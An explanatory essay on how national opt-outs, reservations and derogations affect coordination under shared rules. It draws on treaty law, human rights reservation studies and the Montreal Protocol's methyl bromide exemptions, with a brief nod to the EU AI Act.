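# National opt-outs and derogations in shared technology rules, and whether they undermine coordination

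## What opt-outs are, and how they could help or harm a shared rule

A national opt-out legally releases a country from part of a rule it otherwise shares with others. Opt-outs are common in treaties and in European Union (EU) law. Governments have written them into shared rules on human rights, ozone-depleting chemicals, chemical weapons, arms exports, personal data and, since 2024, artificial intelligence. Some let a country drop a clause, some let it soften one, and some let each government decide how a common standard applies at home.

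Countries usually share a rule on a technology because none can handle the problem alone. Pollution crosses borders, and a company that dislikes one country's law can open a site in another. Opt-outs can harm a shared rule by leaving it binding only on countries that would have behaved well without it, but they can also help by bringing in reluctant countries that would otherwise have stayed out altogether. Telling these cases apart requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

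### The devices

By default, a country that joins a treaty accepts all of it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out rules for treaties themselves, says that consent to only part of a treaty has no effect unless the treaty allows it or the other contracting states agree. Separate rules cover reservations, which are statements a country makes on joining a treaty to exclude or change the legal effect of a provision for itself. For example, the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 but reserved the right to execute people for crimes they had committed before they turned 18.

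A derogation, in the EU sense, is a departure that the rule itself permits under stated conditions. *Directive 2008/68/EC* (2008), on the inland transport of dangerous goods, lets a member state request one for small quantities of certain goods moving within its territory, provided that safety does not suffer. (In human rights law, the same word means suspending rights in an emergency.) An opening clause is a provision of an EU regulation that lets national law add to, specify or vary the common text, which otherwise applies directly and identically in every member state. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for instance, lets each member state pick an age between 13 and 16 at which children can agree on their own to an online service using their data.

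National discretion is looser, because countries agree on the rule but each decides alone how to apply it case by case. For example, the governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, keep common lists of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself on each export licence.

An exclusion clause keeps a whole field outside the rule for every party, as the EU's AI Act does with AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. On paper this is hardly an opt-out, because no country has to ask for it, but in practice it can come close to one if each government decides for itself what its national security covers. *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a survey by the legal scholar Helfer, lists "self-judging exclusions" among the devices that a state can use on its own.

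An exit clause goes further than any of these because it lets a country end all its obligations under a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Helfer cites a random sample of 142 treaties in which 60 percent had an exit clause.

Non-compliance, unlike an opt-out, means breaking the rule without permission. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s capped aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers at 33,000 tons, but two American carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, came out closer to 36,000. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give this as one of several examples from the treaty, along with a Japanese battleship 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced. Under the United Nations convention, a party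 cannot invoke its own law to justify a failure to perform a treaty, so a parliament that legislates against a treaty commitment puts its country in breach and does not create an opt-out.

Scholars don't agree on these names. A contributor to Opinio Juris' *IL/IR Symposium* (2013), commenting on Helfer's typology, disliked the common use of "escape" clause for temporary relief from a treaty. Helfer counts non-compliance as an informal kind of flexibility, and some commentators he cites see it as a safety valve. Treating non-compliance separately is useful in practice because a reservation or derogation is normally on record, so other countries can object, adjust or copy it, while a breach may stay hidden for years. One historian whom Downs and colleagues cite thinks the United States missed most of Japan's naval violations.

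### Why governments want them, and what can go wrong

A government that signs a treaty on a new technology does not know what burdens the treaty will impose on it. Helfer compares flexible provisions to insurance policies because they protect countries if the agreement turns out badly, and so draw in countries that would otherwise refuse. A state whose constitution or courts prevent it from accepting one clause can still accept the rest. Opt-outs can also, arguably, keep a clause strong for the other countries, because negotiators who need everyone to accept every clause tend to settle for what the most reluctant government will accept.

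Opt-outs also save effort. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement on identical terms is wasteful because it offers the same inducements to countries with very different costs, while separate deals tailored to each country require more negotiation. One text with a few permitted variations is a compromise between the two.

The best-known theory of when governments choose flexibility comes from Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*. They assume that states are rational, look ahead, dislike risk and design institutions to serve their own goals. They distinguish adaptive flexibility, which lets a member deal with a shock while the agreement stays in place (for example, through an escape clause on steel imports), from transformative flexibility, which reopens the agreement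 itself. Most opt-outs are closer to the adaptive kind, though many are permanent and need no shock to trigger them. The theory predicts that flexibility should increase with uncertainty about the future and with the severity of disputes over who gains what. It should decrease as the number of members grows, because every renegotiation or special claim then involves more parties.

The evidence for these predictions is suggestive. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001), the article that closed the same project, compared eight case studies. All five that addressed uncertainty supported the prediction about it, and three of the four that addressed disputes over gains supported the prediction about those disputes. Only one tested the prediction about numbers, and its findings supported it. These results are fair support for a theory of why governments write flexible agreements,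 but they don't show whether such agreements work.

Koremenos and colleagues warn that a state can free-ride by reading an escape clause more broadly than the drafters intended. They also report a formal model by Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner in which using an escape clause must have some downside for the government that uses it, since otherwise governments would invoke it whenever the agreement was inconvenient. One country's use of the clause can also weaken compliance elsewhere. Helfer notes that states which would prefer to cooperate invest less in compliance when they expect their partners to shirk.

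Opt-outs carry two further dangers that matter especially for technology, regulatory arbitrage and imitation. Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that a laxer country's rule applies to it, and an opt-out can create the laxer country. Imitation follows when one government spares its industry a cost, because companies in neighbouring countries will ask for the same. Imitation can also be useful. The European Commission describes how member states once had to apply individually, and repeatedly, for permission to use special value-added tax rules that simplified the tax or countered avoidance. Some of the rules proved successful, so in July 2006 the EU opened them to every member, which now only has to inform the others through a committee. Those rules spread because they helped collect tax, but an exception that attracts business from neighbouring countries can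 spread because each government copies it to avoid losing out.

### Depth and participation

The argument that opt-outs allow a stronger rule depends on a supposed trade-off between depth and participation. Depth is how much a rule requires countries to change what they would otherwise do. Participation is how many countries, and how much of the regulated activity, the rule binds.

The definition of depth is essentially that of Downs and colleagues, who introduced it to explain why high rates of compliance with treaties may mean very little. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras with few rehearsals make no more mistakes than orchestras with many. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras that rehearse less play easier pieces. Downs and colleagues argue that compliance with treaties may be high for the same reason, because governments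 mostly agree to do what they were going to do anyway.

In one model, two countries each start with a tariff of 100 percent and consider cutting it. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so the countries must threaten longer retaliation to deter cheating. With the model's numbers, a 5 percent cut requires the threat of two periods of retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

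All this assumes a mixed-motive game, in which each side wants the agreement but would gain more by cheating while the other complies. Downs and colleagues accept that their argument would not hold if most regulation were a matter of pure coordination, like agreeing on a plug socket. Similarly, a country that opts out of a common plug mostly inconveniences itself, whereas one that opts out of a costly safety rule may gain at the others' expense, and they cannot lawfully punish it for using a right they granted.

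In 1996 Downs and colleagues wrote that they did "not know" whether a deep agreement has to be a small one. Two years later, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) set out why founders might admit members in sequence, according to their preferences. In a simplified version of the reasoning, eleven countries differ in how much pollution they tolerate, and those that join vote on one limit for all members. The median member's preference wins. If all eleven join, that is the preference of the sixth-greenest country. If only the five greenest join, it is the preference of the third-greenest, which is stricter.

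Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that this result depends on setting one limit for all countries. If each country can have its own limit, the trade-off disappears in a large class of cases. In his numerical example, the broader treaty is also the deeper one. Without a treaty, four countries would each emit 1 unit and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five sets limits of about 0.51 for the country that proposes it, 0.11 for each of three others and 1.34 for the fifth, which reduces the total to about 2.2. If the four leave the fifth out, the fifth goes on emitting 2, the other four have less reason to make deep cuts, and the total is about 3.5.

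In Gilligan's model, a tailored obligation helps, but a full opt-out helps only if the country accepts something else in return, such as inspections or other clauses. The heavy emitter in the treaty gets a softer limit and still cuts its emissions by a third. A full opt-out from the limit would put it back at 2 units, the same level as when the others exclude it.

Gilligan's assumptions also remove two difficulties that technology rules face. First, any invited country that refuses the treaty blocks it for everyone in that round, so no country can stay outside and benefit from the others' restraint, though the fifth country would prefer to be left out. Second, countries do not increase their own activity when others reduce theirs, so the model has no leakage, or movement of regulated activity to places where the rule does not apply. Gilligan agrees that the trade-off is real where the identical-policy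 assumption holds, as with Europe's single currency.

Later research has qualified the trade-off between depth and participation without settling it. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the dilemma too simple because depth has several dimensions. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off appears in a group's initial trade agreement, where members of large groups want very different things, but expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a choice between narrow, deep agreements that last and broad, shallow ones that don't. The safest reading is that broad participation need not reduce depth, but easily can when everyone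 must accept the same terms.

### Ten countries

The following invented example takes leakage into account again. Ten countries each carry out 10 units of a risky activity, for a total of 100. They can choose between two treaties with the same safety standard. Six countries would join the strict treaty, which allows no opt-outs, and all ten would join the flexible one, which lets any member opt out of the standard. In the first case, one member of the flexible treaty opts out.

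If no regulated activity moves between countries, the strict treaty covers 60 units and the flexible one 90. If half of the regulated activity moves to countries where the standard does not apply, the strict treaty covers 30 units and the flexible one 45. The flexible treaty still covers more, but the single country that opted out now hosts 55 units, more than half of the world's total. If five countries opt out instead of one, the flexible treaty covers 50 units without movement and 25 with it, less than the strict treaty in both cases.

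| Units covered by the standard | Nothing moves | Half of the regulated activity moves |
|---|---|---|
| Strict treaty, six members | 60 | 30 |
| Flexible treaty, ten members, one opts out | 90 | 45 |
| Flexible treaty, ten members, five opt out | 50 | 25 |

The tipping point is four opt-outs, where the two treaties cover the same amount. We can therefore learn little from the size of the membership until we know how many members opt out of the standard, and one opt-out becomes five when other members copy the first.

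The comparison also assumes that activity is equally mobile under both treaties, which may not be true. Activity may move more readily to a country that opts out but stays inside the agreement than to one outside it, because the first could have better trade ties and carry less stigma. If nothing moves under the strict treaty, the flexible treaty with one opt-out loses its advantage once a third of its regulated activity has moved.

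The depth of the standard matters as well. Suppose the flexible treaty had to weaken its standard to attract ten members. If the strict standard halves the danger of each of the 60 units it covers, then with no movement it removes as much danger as 30 units pose. The flexible treaty covers 90 units, so it has to cut the danger of each by a third to match that. If it cuts less, the smaller treaty removes more danger.

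The example so far assumes that harm adds up unit by unit, so covering 90 units is better than covering 60. But if a single unregulated laboratory is enough to release a pathogen that spreads around the world, a treaty works only if it covers every unit. Both treaties then fail, because the strict one leaves 40 units unregulated and the flexible one leaves 10.

Wider coverage can still reduce the risk of disaster when each unregulated unit has only a small chance of causing it. If that chance is 5 percent and independent for each unit, the chance that at least one causes the disaster is about 87 percent with 40 units outside the treaty and 40 percent with 10. If the chance per unit is 50 percent, the disaster is more than 99.9 percent likely in both cases. For dangers of this kind, one opt-out can defeat the purpose of a rule that everyone else obeys. Keeping the reluctant country out of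 the treaty doesn't help either. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of German factories polluting water that flows to the Netherlands, where an agreement without Germany hardly solves the Dutch problem.

### Where the activity happens and where the product is sold

Whether activity moves between countries depends a good deal on what triggers the rule. A rule based on place of activity covers what happens on a country's territory, such as making a chemical or running a laboratory, while one based on place of sale covers whatever reaches the country's market, wherever its maker is.

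Suppose that each of the ten countries in the earlier example, including the one that opts out, also buys 10 units of the product. Under a rule on place of activity, a factory can avoid the standard by moving to the tenth country, which is how coverage fell from 90 to 45. Under a rule on place of sale, the other nine countries still buy 90 units, and those units must meet the standard even if every factory relocates. At most, the 10 units bought in the tenth country escape it. A government that opts out to attract factories therefore gains much less.

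From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. It had little success, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 governments instead required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Downs and colleagues, drawing on work by Ronald Mitchell, report that compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Ports could now detain a ship or turn it away if it lacked the right certificate, and a single day's detention cost the operator some $20,000. These port controls may not explain all of the improvement, because a tank is also much easier to inspect than a discharge on the open sea. But a shipowner who needs the ports of countries that apply the rule cannot avoid it by registering the ship elsewhere.

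Rules on selling a product work when the danger travels with it, or when an inspector can tell how a firm made it. They do little about accidents where the product is made, and they don't affect organisations that sell nothing, such as a state weapons laboratory or a company that builds a powerful AI system and keeps it for internal use.

### Four questions for every case

Opt-outs can therefore strengthen or weaken a rule, and the general arguments are not enough to predict which will happen. The outcome depends on the answers to four questions.

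1. What did the rule leave to national choice? A right to vary a reporting deadline and a right to ignore the central prohibition are both opt-outs, and only the second can do much harm.
2. Which countries used the choice? Ten countries may hold a right that only one exercises. It also matters how much of the activity the users host, since one large producer can outweigh a dozen small ones.
3. Did firms or risky activity move in response? This is the hardest question to answer, because companies relocate for tax, staff and electricity too. An absence of recorded movement may only mean that nobody measured it.
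4. Did anyone close the gap later? Governments can let an exemption expire, withdraw a reservation or tighten the text, and an opt-out that brings a country in and then lapses has cost the others only some time. One that acquires an industry to defend it may be permanent.

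## Reservations to human rights treaties: the best-measured evidence on compliance

Answering these questions statistically requires hundreds of recorded opt-outs, and human rights treaties have by far the most. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) examined a random sample of 234 international agreements for substantive reservations made when the agreements opened for signature. At least one state had made such a reservation to 32 percent of the human rights agreements, compared with 13 percent for security, 2 percent for the environment and 1 percent for economics. Human rights treaties also have the only large statistical literature on what happens after a state makes a reservation. They are therefore the best place to look for an effect on compliance, though they are poorly suited to studying regulatory arbitrage because a country that breaches a human rights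 treaty seldom draws activity away from the others.

### How the law came to allow reservations

Under the traditional rule, a reservation was valid only if every other party accepted it, because a treaty was seen as a contract that no party could change alone. The Genocide Convention of 1948 made this rule hard to keep. It had no article on reservations, and just before its adoption some delegates had announced that their governments could join only with reservations. When governments made reservations, others objected. In November 1950 the United Nations General Assembly asked for a legal opinion on whether a country could be a party while keeping a reservation that some parties, but not all, rejected.

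In *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), an advisory opinion decided by seven votes to five, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, kept the unanimity rule as a principle but relaxed it for this convention. The United Nations wanted nearly every country to join. The General Assembly had also settled the text by majority votes, so a state that lost a vote on one clause might need a reservation to join at all. The lack of an article on reservations did not amount to a ban, since drafters may leave one out simply to avoid inviting many reservations.

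The judges replaced the unanimity requirement with the "object and purpose" test. A state that keeps a contested reservation is still a party if the reservation is compatible with the convention's purpose, and otherwise it is not. Each party applies the test for itself, so one that finds the reservation incompatible can treat the reserving state as a non-party while another treats it as a party.

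Articles 19 to 23 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out a general procedure for reservations. Article 19 lets a state make a reservation when it signs or joins a treaty, unless the treaty forbids it or permits only certain other reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 20, the other states then usually have twelve months to object, and silence counts as acceptance. The reserving state becomes a party as soon as one other state accepts. The older rule that every party must accept a reservation still applies to treaties among a limited number of states that depend on everyone applying the whole text.

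Under Article 21, a reservation's effects differ from one pair of countries to the next. Suppose country R reserves against a clause on adoption. Country A accepts, so the clause changes for both countries in their dealings with each other. Country B objects but accepts the treaty being in force with R, so the part of the clause that R reserved against does not apply between them. Country C objects and declares that it wants no treaty relations with R, so the treaty is not in force between them. Nothing changes among A, B and C. Under Article 22, R can withdraw its reservation at any time without the other countries' consent. Article 23 requires all of these steps to be in writing.

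It makes little difference to the reserving state whether another state accepts its reservation or makes an ordinary objection, because it escapes the clause either way. An objection has much effect only if the objecting state is willing to give up the whole treaty with the reserving state, and in human rights that would do nothing for the people the treaty protects.

### Who decides whether a reservation is valid

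No court or committee reviews reservations automatically, and the Vienna Convention does not define "object and purpose". In practice, the other members of a treaty do most of the checking. Boyes and colleagues (2023), in *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime*, counted 597 objections to reservations in nine core human rights treaties up to 2014. The Netherlands, Sweden, Germany, Finland and Norway objected most often. About 30 percent of objections alleged a conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. Most objectors still let the treaty enter into force between themselves and the reserving state.

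Some objecting states go further and "sever" the reservation, which means they treat the reserving state as a party to the whole treaty, including the clause it tried to exclude. This is hard to reconcile with the judges' starting principle in 1951, that a treaty binds a state only with its consent. The expert committees that monitor the main human rights treaties also urge governments to withdraw reservations, but their recommendations are not binding.

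Some of the sharpest disputes over reservations concern the 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW). Several Muslim-majority states invoked Islamic law in their reservations, and several European states formally objected. Monforte (2017) describes how the dispute turned a political conflict over women's rights into a seemingly technical legal one.

A reservation may keep a dispute out of court even when the treaty provides for one. Article IX of the Genocide Convention sends disputes to the International Court of Justice, but some states joined without accepting that article. Orakhelashvili's *From Rwanda to Sudan* counts about 16 such reservations still in place and about 12 objections to them. It argues that the reservations are invalid because the convention cannot achieve its purpose if no court can interpret it with authority. The Court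 has not taken this view. In 2006 it gave effect to Rwanda's reservation, which Rwanda later withdrew, and declined to hear a claim by the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In May 2025 it removed Sudan's genocide case against the United Arab Emirates from its list because the Emirates had made the same reservation.

### Which states reserve, and against what

*Qualified Ratification* (Neumayer 2007) found that liberal democracies entered more reservations to six core human rights treaties than other countries did. The count included "understandings" and "declarations", which can have the same effect as reservations under another name. The result fits the common view that reservations come mostly from governments that take a treaty seriously and want to promise only what they can deliver. Another common view is that reservations let governments that care little about human rights look respectable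 without giving anything up, but in that case liberal democracies should have entered fewer than other countries.

Work by Thomas Miles and Eric Posner, cited by Koremenos and Hong, shows the same pattern. The average European country attached reservations to 44 percent of the multilateral treaties it joined, and the average Latin American country to 17 percent. But counting reservations gives equal weight to one about procedure and one that removes the treaty's central duty. It also cannot show that a democracy's reservations are harmless, since a government with independent courts has more reason to exclude a clause because its own judges might enforce it.

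McKibben and Western (2018), in *‘Reserved Ratification’*, looked more closely at the kinds of reservation governments choose. They applied event history analysis, which estimates what makes an event more or less likely over time, to an original dataset of reservations to UN-registered treaties. They found that how much trouble a treaty would cause a country's executive helps explain how that executive uses reservations. States with common law or Islamic law systems also reserve more often than those with civil law systems.

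Countries enter reservations to only a small share of the provisions in human rights treaties. *Reserving Rights* (Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky 2020) coded reservations paragraph by paragraph in ten core treaties. An enlarged version of its dataset contains 1,013 reservations across 77,821 pairs of ratifying country and provision, a rate of 1.3 percent. At that rate, a treaty with 50 provisions would attract about two reservations for every three countries that joined.

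Zvobgo and colleagues found that states were more likely to reserve against demanding provisions, meaning those that create a strong and precise obligation and require action at home. An example is the rule in the Convention against Torture that no state may send a person to a country where there are substantial grounds to fear torture. The type of government and legal system did not fully explain the pattern, which suggests that governments assess the text clause by clause. The low average number of reservations is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because they fall disproportionately on the clauses that require the most change.

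### Whether states that reserve improve less

None of this shows what happens after a state joins. CEDAW is the natural test because it has the most reservations of the United Nations' core human rights treaties, from around 60 countries, according to the Swedish Gender Equality Agency's *The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women*. Most of the reservations concern Article 16, on equality in marriage and family life.

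Kreutzer and Mitchell (2024), in *The Three R's of CEDAW Commitment*, compared states year by year from 1981 to 2019. States that ratified with reservations were less likely to see women's rights improve than states that ratified without them. The kind of reservation also differed. States with worse records tended to reserve against the articles most central to the treaty, while those with better records chose procedural or less important ones. On average, 29 states had reserved against each article that Kreutzer and Mitchell class as core, and 7 against each of the other articles with any reservations. (The core group includes Article 29, on settling disputes, so it is not purely a list of women's rights.)

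Their results also complicate Neumayer's. For CEDAW, more democratic countries were less likely to reserve, while wealthier ones reserved more. One possible reason for the difference is that Neumayer pooled six treaties, and CEDAW's central articles on family law meet a particular kind of resistance. Whatever the reason, the number of reservations is a poor guide to a country's intentions unless we also know which articles they exclude.

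The CEDAW result could be misleading if the governments that reserve are the ones that already expect not to comply. In a hypothetical case, 100 governments join a treaty that has no effect, and half of them were already planning reforms. Of the 50 planning reforms, 40 join in full and 10 reserve; for the other 50, those numbers are reversed. If every government then does what it had planned, 80 percent of full members improve but only 20 percent of reserving members do, a 60-point gap that the reservations did not cause.

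There is good reason to worry about this in the real studies. Governments that reserve against demanding clauses presumably do so because they expect compliance to be difficult. Boyes and colleagues also cite earlier research in which governments reserved more when the treaty was stricter than their own law and their courts were likely to enforce it. We would expect less improvement from these governments with or without a reservation.

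Neumayer, McKibben and Western, and Zvobgo and colleagues studied why states enter reservations, so their designs do not measure how reservations affect compliance. By comparing provisions, Zvobgo and colleagues can rule out the explanation that some governments just dislike human rights treaties in general, since that would not explain why reservations cluster on the demanding paragraphs.

Kreutzer and Mitchell address this problem by using Heckman selection models alongside ordinary regressions. These models first estimate how likely a state is to enter the group under study, then use that estimate to correct the comparison of outcomes. Kreutzer and Mitchell also have data on wealth, population, war, democracy, legal tradition and women's organisations. The result still holds, which is better evidence than the raw gap. But a selection model corrects for unobserved factors only if its assumptions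 about them are right, and a government's private plan to leave family law alone is the sort of factor that could violate those assumptions.

The reservation itself could plausibly do damage too. If a treaty works partly because judges and campaigners can cite it at home, a government that excludes an article makes it harder for them to rely on that article. A reservation to a central article is good evidence that a country will improve less, and probably part of the reason, though the statistics don't show how large a part.

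Even if Kreutzer and Mitchell's headline result were a firm causal estimate, it would not settle whether the treaty should have allowed reservations, because it compares joining with reservations to joining in full. If the drafters had banned reservations, some of the reserving states would have stayed out, and for those states the relevant comparison is between joining with reservations and not joining at all.

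The Convention on the Rights of the Child shows that partial membership can be worthwhile. By December 2012, fifteen states had reservations to its article on adoption, among them Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Koremenos and Hong explain that many Islamic states instead use *kafala*, which lets a family raise a child permanently without the child taking its name or inheriting from it. Canada made a reservation to protect the customs of its indigenous peoples. A country with such a reservation is still bound by the rest of the treaty and has another way to care for the child. A CEDAW member that excludes equality in marriage gives up much more of that treaty's purpose.

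### Why some reservations disappear

In Koremenos and Hong's sample, 13 human rights agreements had drawn substantive reservations at signature. States had since withdrawn reservations to more than half of those agreements. They report that 25 states have withdrawn reservations to CEDAW. They take these withdrawals as evidence against the view that states make reservations merely to make non-compliance easier, since states with that motive would have no reason to withdraw them.

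Whether a state withdraws a reservation depends heavily on why it made it. States had withdrawn only 1 of 37 reservations to the convention against racial discrimination. Twenty states had reserved against its Article 4, which requires members to outlaw racist propaganda. That requirement conflicts with free speech protections in several constitutions, including that of the United States. A new government can withdraw a reservation that reflected a former ruler's preferences, as Koremenos and Hong suggest happened with Chile's reservations to the Convention against Torture after Augusto Pinochet left power, but a constitution is much harder to change.

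Outside pressure may help persuade states to withdraw reservations. Boyes and colleagues examined withdrawals of reservations to nine treaties between 1966 and 2014, and found that each objection after the first was associated with a rise of roughly one percentage point in the likelihood of withdrawal. The effect levelled off after a handful of objections. States under periodic review by a treaty's expert committee were about 12 percentage points more likely to withdraw a reservation in the same year. Pakistan fits this pattern. Several governments objected to its reservations to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Amnesty International and others campaigned against them in June 2011, and Pakistan withdrew reservations later that year.

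Boyes and colleagues also had a selection problem, because only a state that has made a reservation can withdraw it. They modelled the decisions to reserve and to withdraw together, and used a country's legal system as an "instrument", a factor that should affect withdrawal only by affecting whether the state reserved. That assumption is questionable, because if Islamic family law leads a government to reserve, the same law may well stop it from withdrawing later, as free-speech clauses seem to have done with reservations to Article 4.

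The 12-point figure needs particular caution. Boyes and colleagues describe their variable for periodic review as equal to one if a state is under review in the year it withdraws a reservation. A reservation that stays in place has no withdrawal year, so this definition may account for some of the effect. They also acknowledge that they could not observe private diplomacy, and they did not model how conditions within a country changed over time. A withdrawal is a change in a legal commitment, and their study was not designed to measure whether the government then treats people differently.

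### How far the evidence applies to technology

In the earlier example of ten countries, human rights treaties belong in the column where nothing moves. If one government refuses to protect religious freedom, its own citizens suffer, but other governments remain just as able to protect theirs. The CEDAW study therefore provides some evidence about how a reserving country behaves, but almost none about how its choice affects the behaviour of others. For a technology whose producers can relocate, that effect on others could be the larger part of the harm.

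Koremenos and Hong sort agreements by the problem their members face. Under a ban on child labour, one state may define a child as anyone under 18 and another as anyone under 15. The first would like the second to go further, but both still prefer this loose agreement to none. In arms control, by contrast, if two rivals promise only to "reduce" their missiles and one cuts far more than the other, it may wish it had never signed. About half of the human rights agreements in the sample involved strong disagreement over terms without any need to match the other side exactly, compared with 21 percent of the security agreements and 14 percent of the environmental ones.

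These differences seem to affect where reservations appear. In the sample, 60 agreements required members to coordinate closely, and states had made substantive reservations to only two of them. Where each member would gain by cheating while the others complied, the odds of a reservation were about one-sixth of the odds elsewhere, with other factors held constant. That estimate is only weakly significant, and only 21 agreements in the sample had any substantive reservations. Still, once Koremenos and Hong allowed for the number of parties, the type of problem and a few other factors, whether an agreement concerned human rights explained almost nothing. If they are right, reservations to a technology rule depend more on whether its members compete, and a rule on a contested technology resembles an arms control agreement more than it does the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

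The law of reservations also fits such rules badly. It assumes that members can adjust their obligations pair by pair, so that if R is exempt from a clause, A is exempt from it towards R. This doesn't help with human rights, because no country gains from being free to ignore its own citizens' rights in its relations with R. Koremenos and Hong cite Belgium's former reservation to CEDAW, which preserved male succession to the throne and gave other states nothing they could use in return. A production cap can't be adjusted pair by pair either, since a factory cannot obey the cap towards one country and exceed it towards another. If A responds to R's reservation by producing more, every other member suffers along with R.

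The evidence on selection and timing carries over best to technology rules. Governments tend to opt out of the rules that would burden them most, so a reservation to a central clause deserves more attention than several to minor ones. Outside pressure may persuade a government to withdraw an opt-out, but one rooted in a constitution can last for decades. Evidence from human rights treaties cannot show whether an industry would entrench a technology exemption in the same way. Drafters can avoid that risk by forbidding reservations, as they did for the articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but governments may then seek exemptions by other means.

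## The Montreal Protocol: two exemptions for the same chemical

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also forbids reservations. Governments that wanted relief had to write an exemption into the text or win one from the other parties later. They did both for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests, fungi and weeds before planting, and that shippers use to fumigate timber, grain and fruit. The treaty banned its production and consumption in developed countries from 2005 and in developing countries from 2015. Farmers could continue "critical" uses after those dates if the parties gave permission, usually a year at a time. The ban never covered quarantine and pre-shipment uses, which protect against pests in traded goods.

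The critical-use exemption is a derogation, and the parties describe such exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations" in *Decision Ex.II/1*. The quarantine exemption is an exclusion clause. Comparing them keeps the chemical, the treaty and most of the countries the same, although the pests and customers differ.

### How a country obtained a critical-use exemption

American growers applied each September to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as EPA's *Methyl Bromide* explains, and the government then decided what to request from the other parties. The uses were narrow. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* includes, for example, Michigan growers of cucurbits (the cucumber and melon family) whose soil has moderate to severe disease.

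The government then had to apply the test in *Decision IX/6*, which the parties had adopted in 1997. A use was critical only if losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt the market and the user had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, the country could produce or import more only if it had done everything feasible to minimise use and emissions, could not meet the need from existing stocks, and was making an appropriate effort to develop substitutes and get them approved. Developed countries had to show that they had research programmes for this work.

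Next, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a body of experts that advises the parties, and its methyl bromide committee checked every part of the test except market disruption, which the decision left to the nominating government. According to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), the committee could recommend the full amount, recommend less, or declare itself unable to assess the request and ask for more information. The parties then decided at their annual meeting. A country that wanted more for a later year had to nominate again, report on its stocks, and submit a plan for ending the use.

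Canada made its last request early in 2024, when it nominated 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, where concerns about groundwater ruled out the main substitute fumigants. The committee put questions to Canada and provisionally recommended the full amount. The parties approved it for 2025 in *Decision XXXVI/8*, which also records Canada's commitment not to request an exemption for 2026.

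Decision IX/7 gave countries a faster route for emergencies. A country could use up to 20 tonnes after notifying the secretariat, and the experts evaluated the use afterwards.

### From 16,050 tonnes to 2.85

Governments submitted more than 140 nominations for 2005 and one for 2025, and TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) records no new nominations in 2026. The table shows nominations for selected years alongside consumption under the quarantine exemption. The Ozone Secretariat (2024), the treaty's administrative office, estimates that this consumption has been around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than two decades.

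| Year | Critical use nominated (tonnes) | Critical use approved (tonnes) | US share of approved | Quarantine and pre-shipment consumption (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 60% | about 10,000 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 77% | about 10,000 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 88% | about 10,000 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 91% | about 10,000 |
| 2016 | 682 | 658 | 36% | about 10,000 |
| 2021 | 90 | 70 | 0 | 10,401 |
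| 2022 | 44 | 44 | 0 | 8,126 |
| 2024 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 8,003 |
| 2025 | 3 | 3 | 0 | – |

Over the whole period, the parties approved about 61,800 tonnes of critical use, and the United States received about 41,900 tonnes (68 percent) of it. The US share rose at first because other parties stopped requesting exemptions sooner. The European Union received 4,393 tonnes for 2005 and requested nothing after 2008, while the last US exemption was for 2016. The US share fell in the final years partly because developing countries reached their own deadline in 2015 and began applying for exemptions.

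### The dispute over American requests and stockpiles

The parties argued hardest before the first exemption took effect. The United States requested 10,754 tonnes for 2005, which was 42 percent of the 1991 baseline of 25,528 tonnes given in *Other Regulatory Information*. The phase-out schedule had already limited developed countries to 30 percent of their baselines in 2003. If the parties had approved the whole request as new production, American output could have risen in 2005, the year it was supposed to end. The European Union and others objected. The parties failed to agree at their regular meeting in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary one in March 2004.

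Under the compromise, the parties eventually approved 9,553 tonnes of American critical use for 2005 but set a lower limit on new production and imports, so users had to take the rest from stocks. The United States later reported producing or importing 7,613 tonnes for critical uses that year, just under 30 percent of its baseline.

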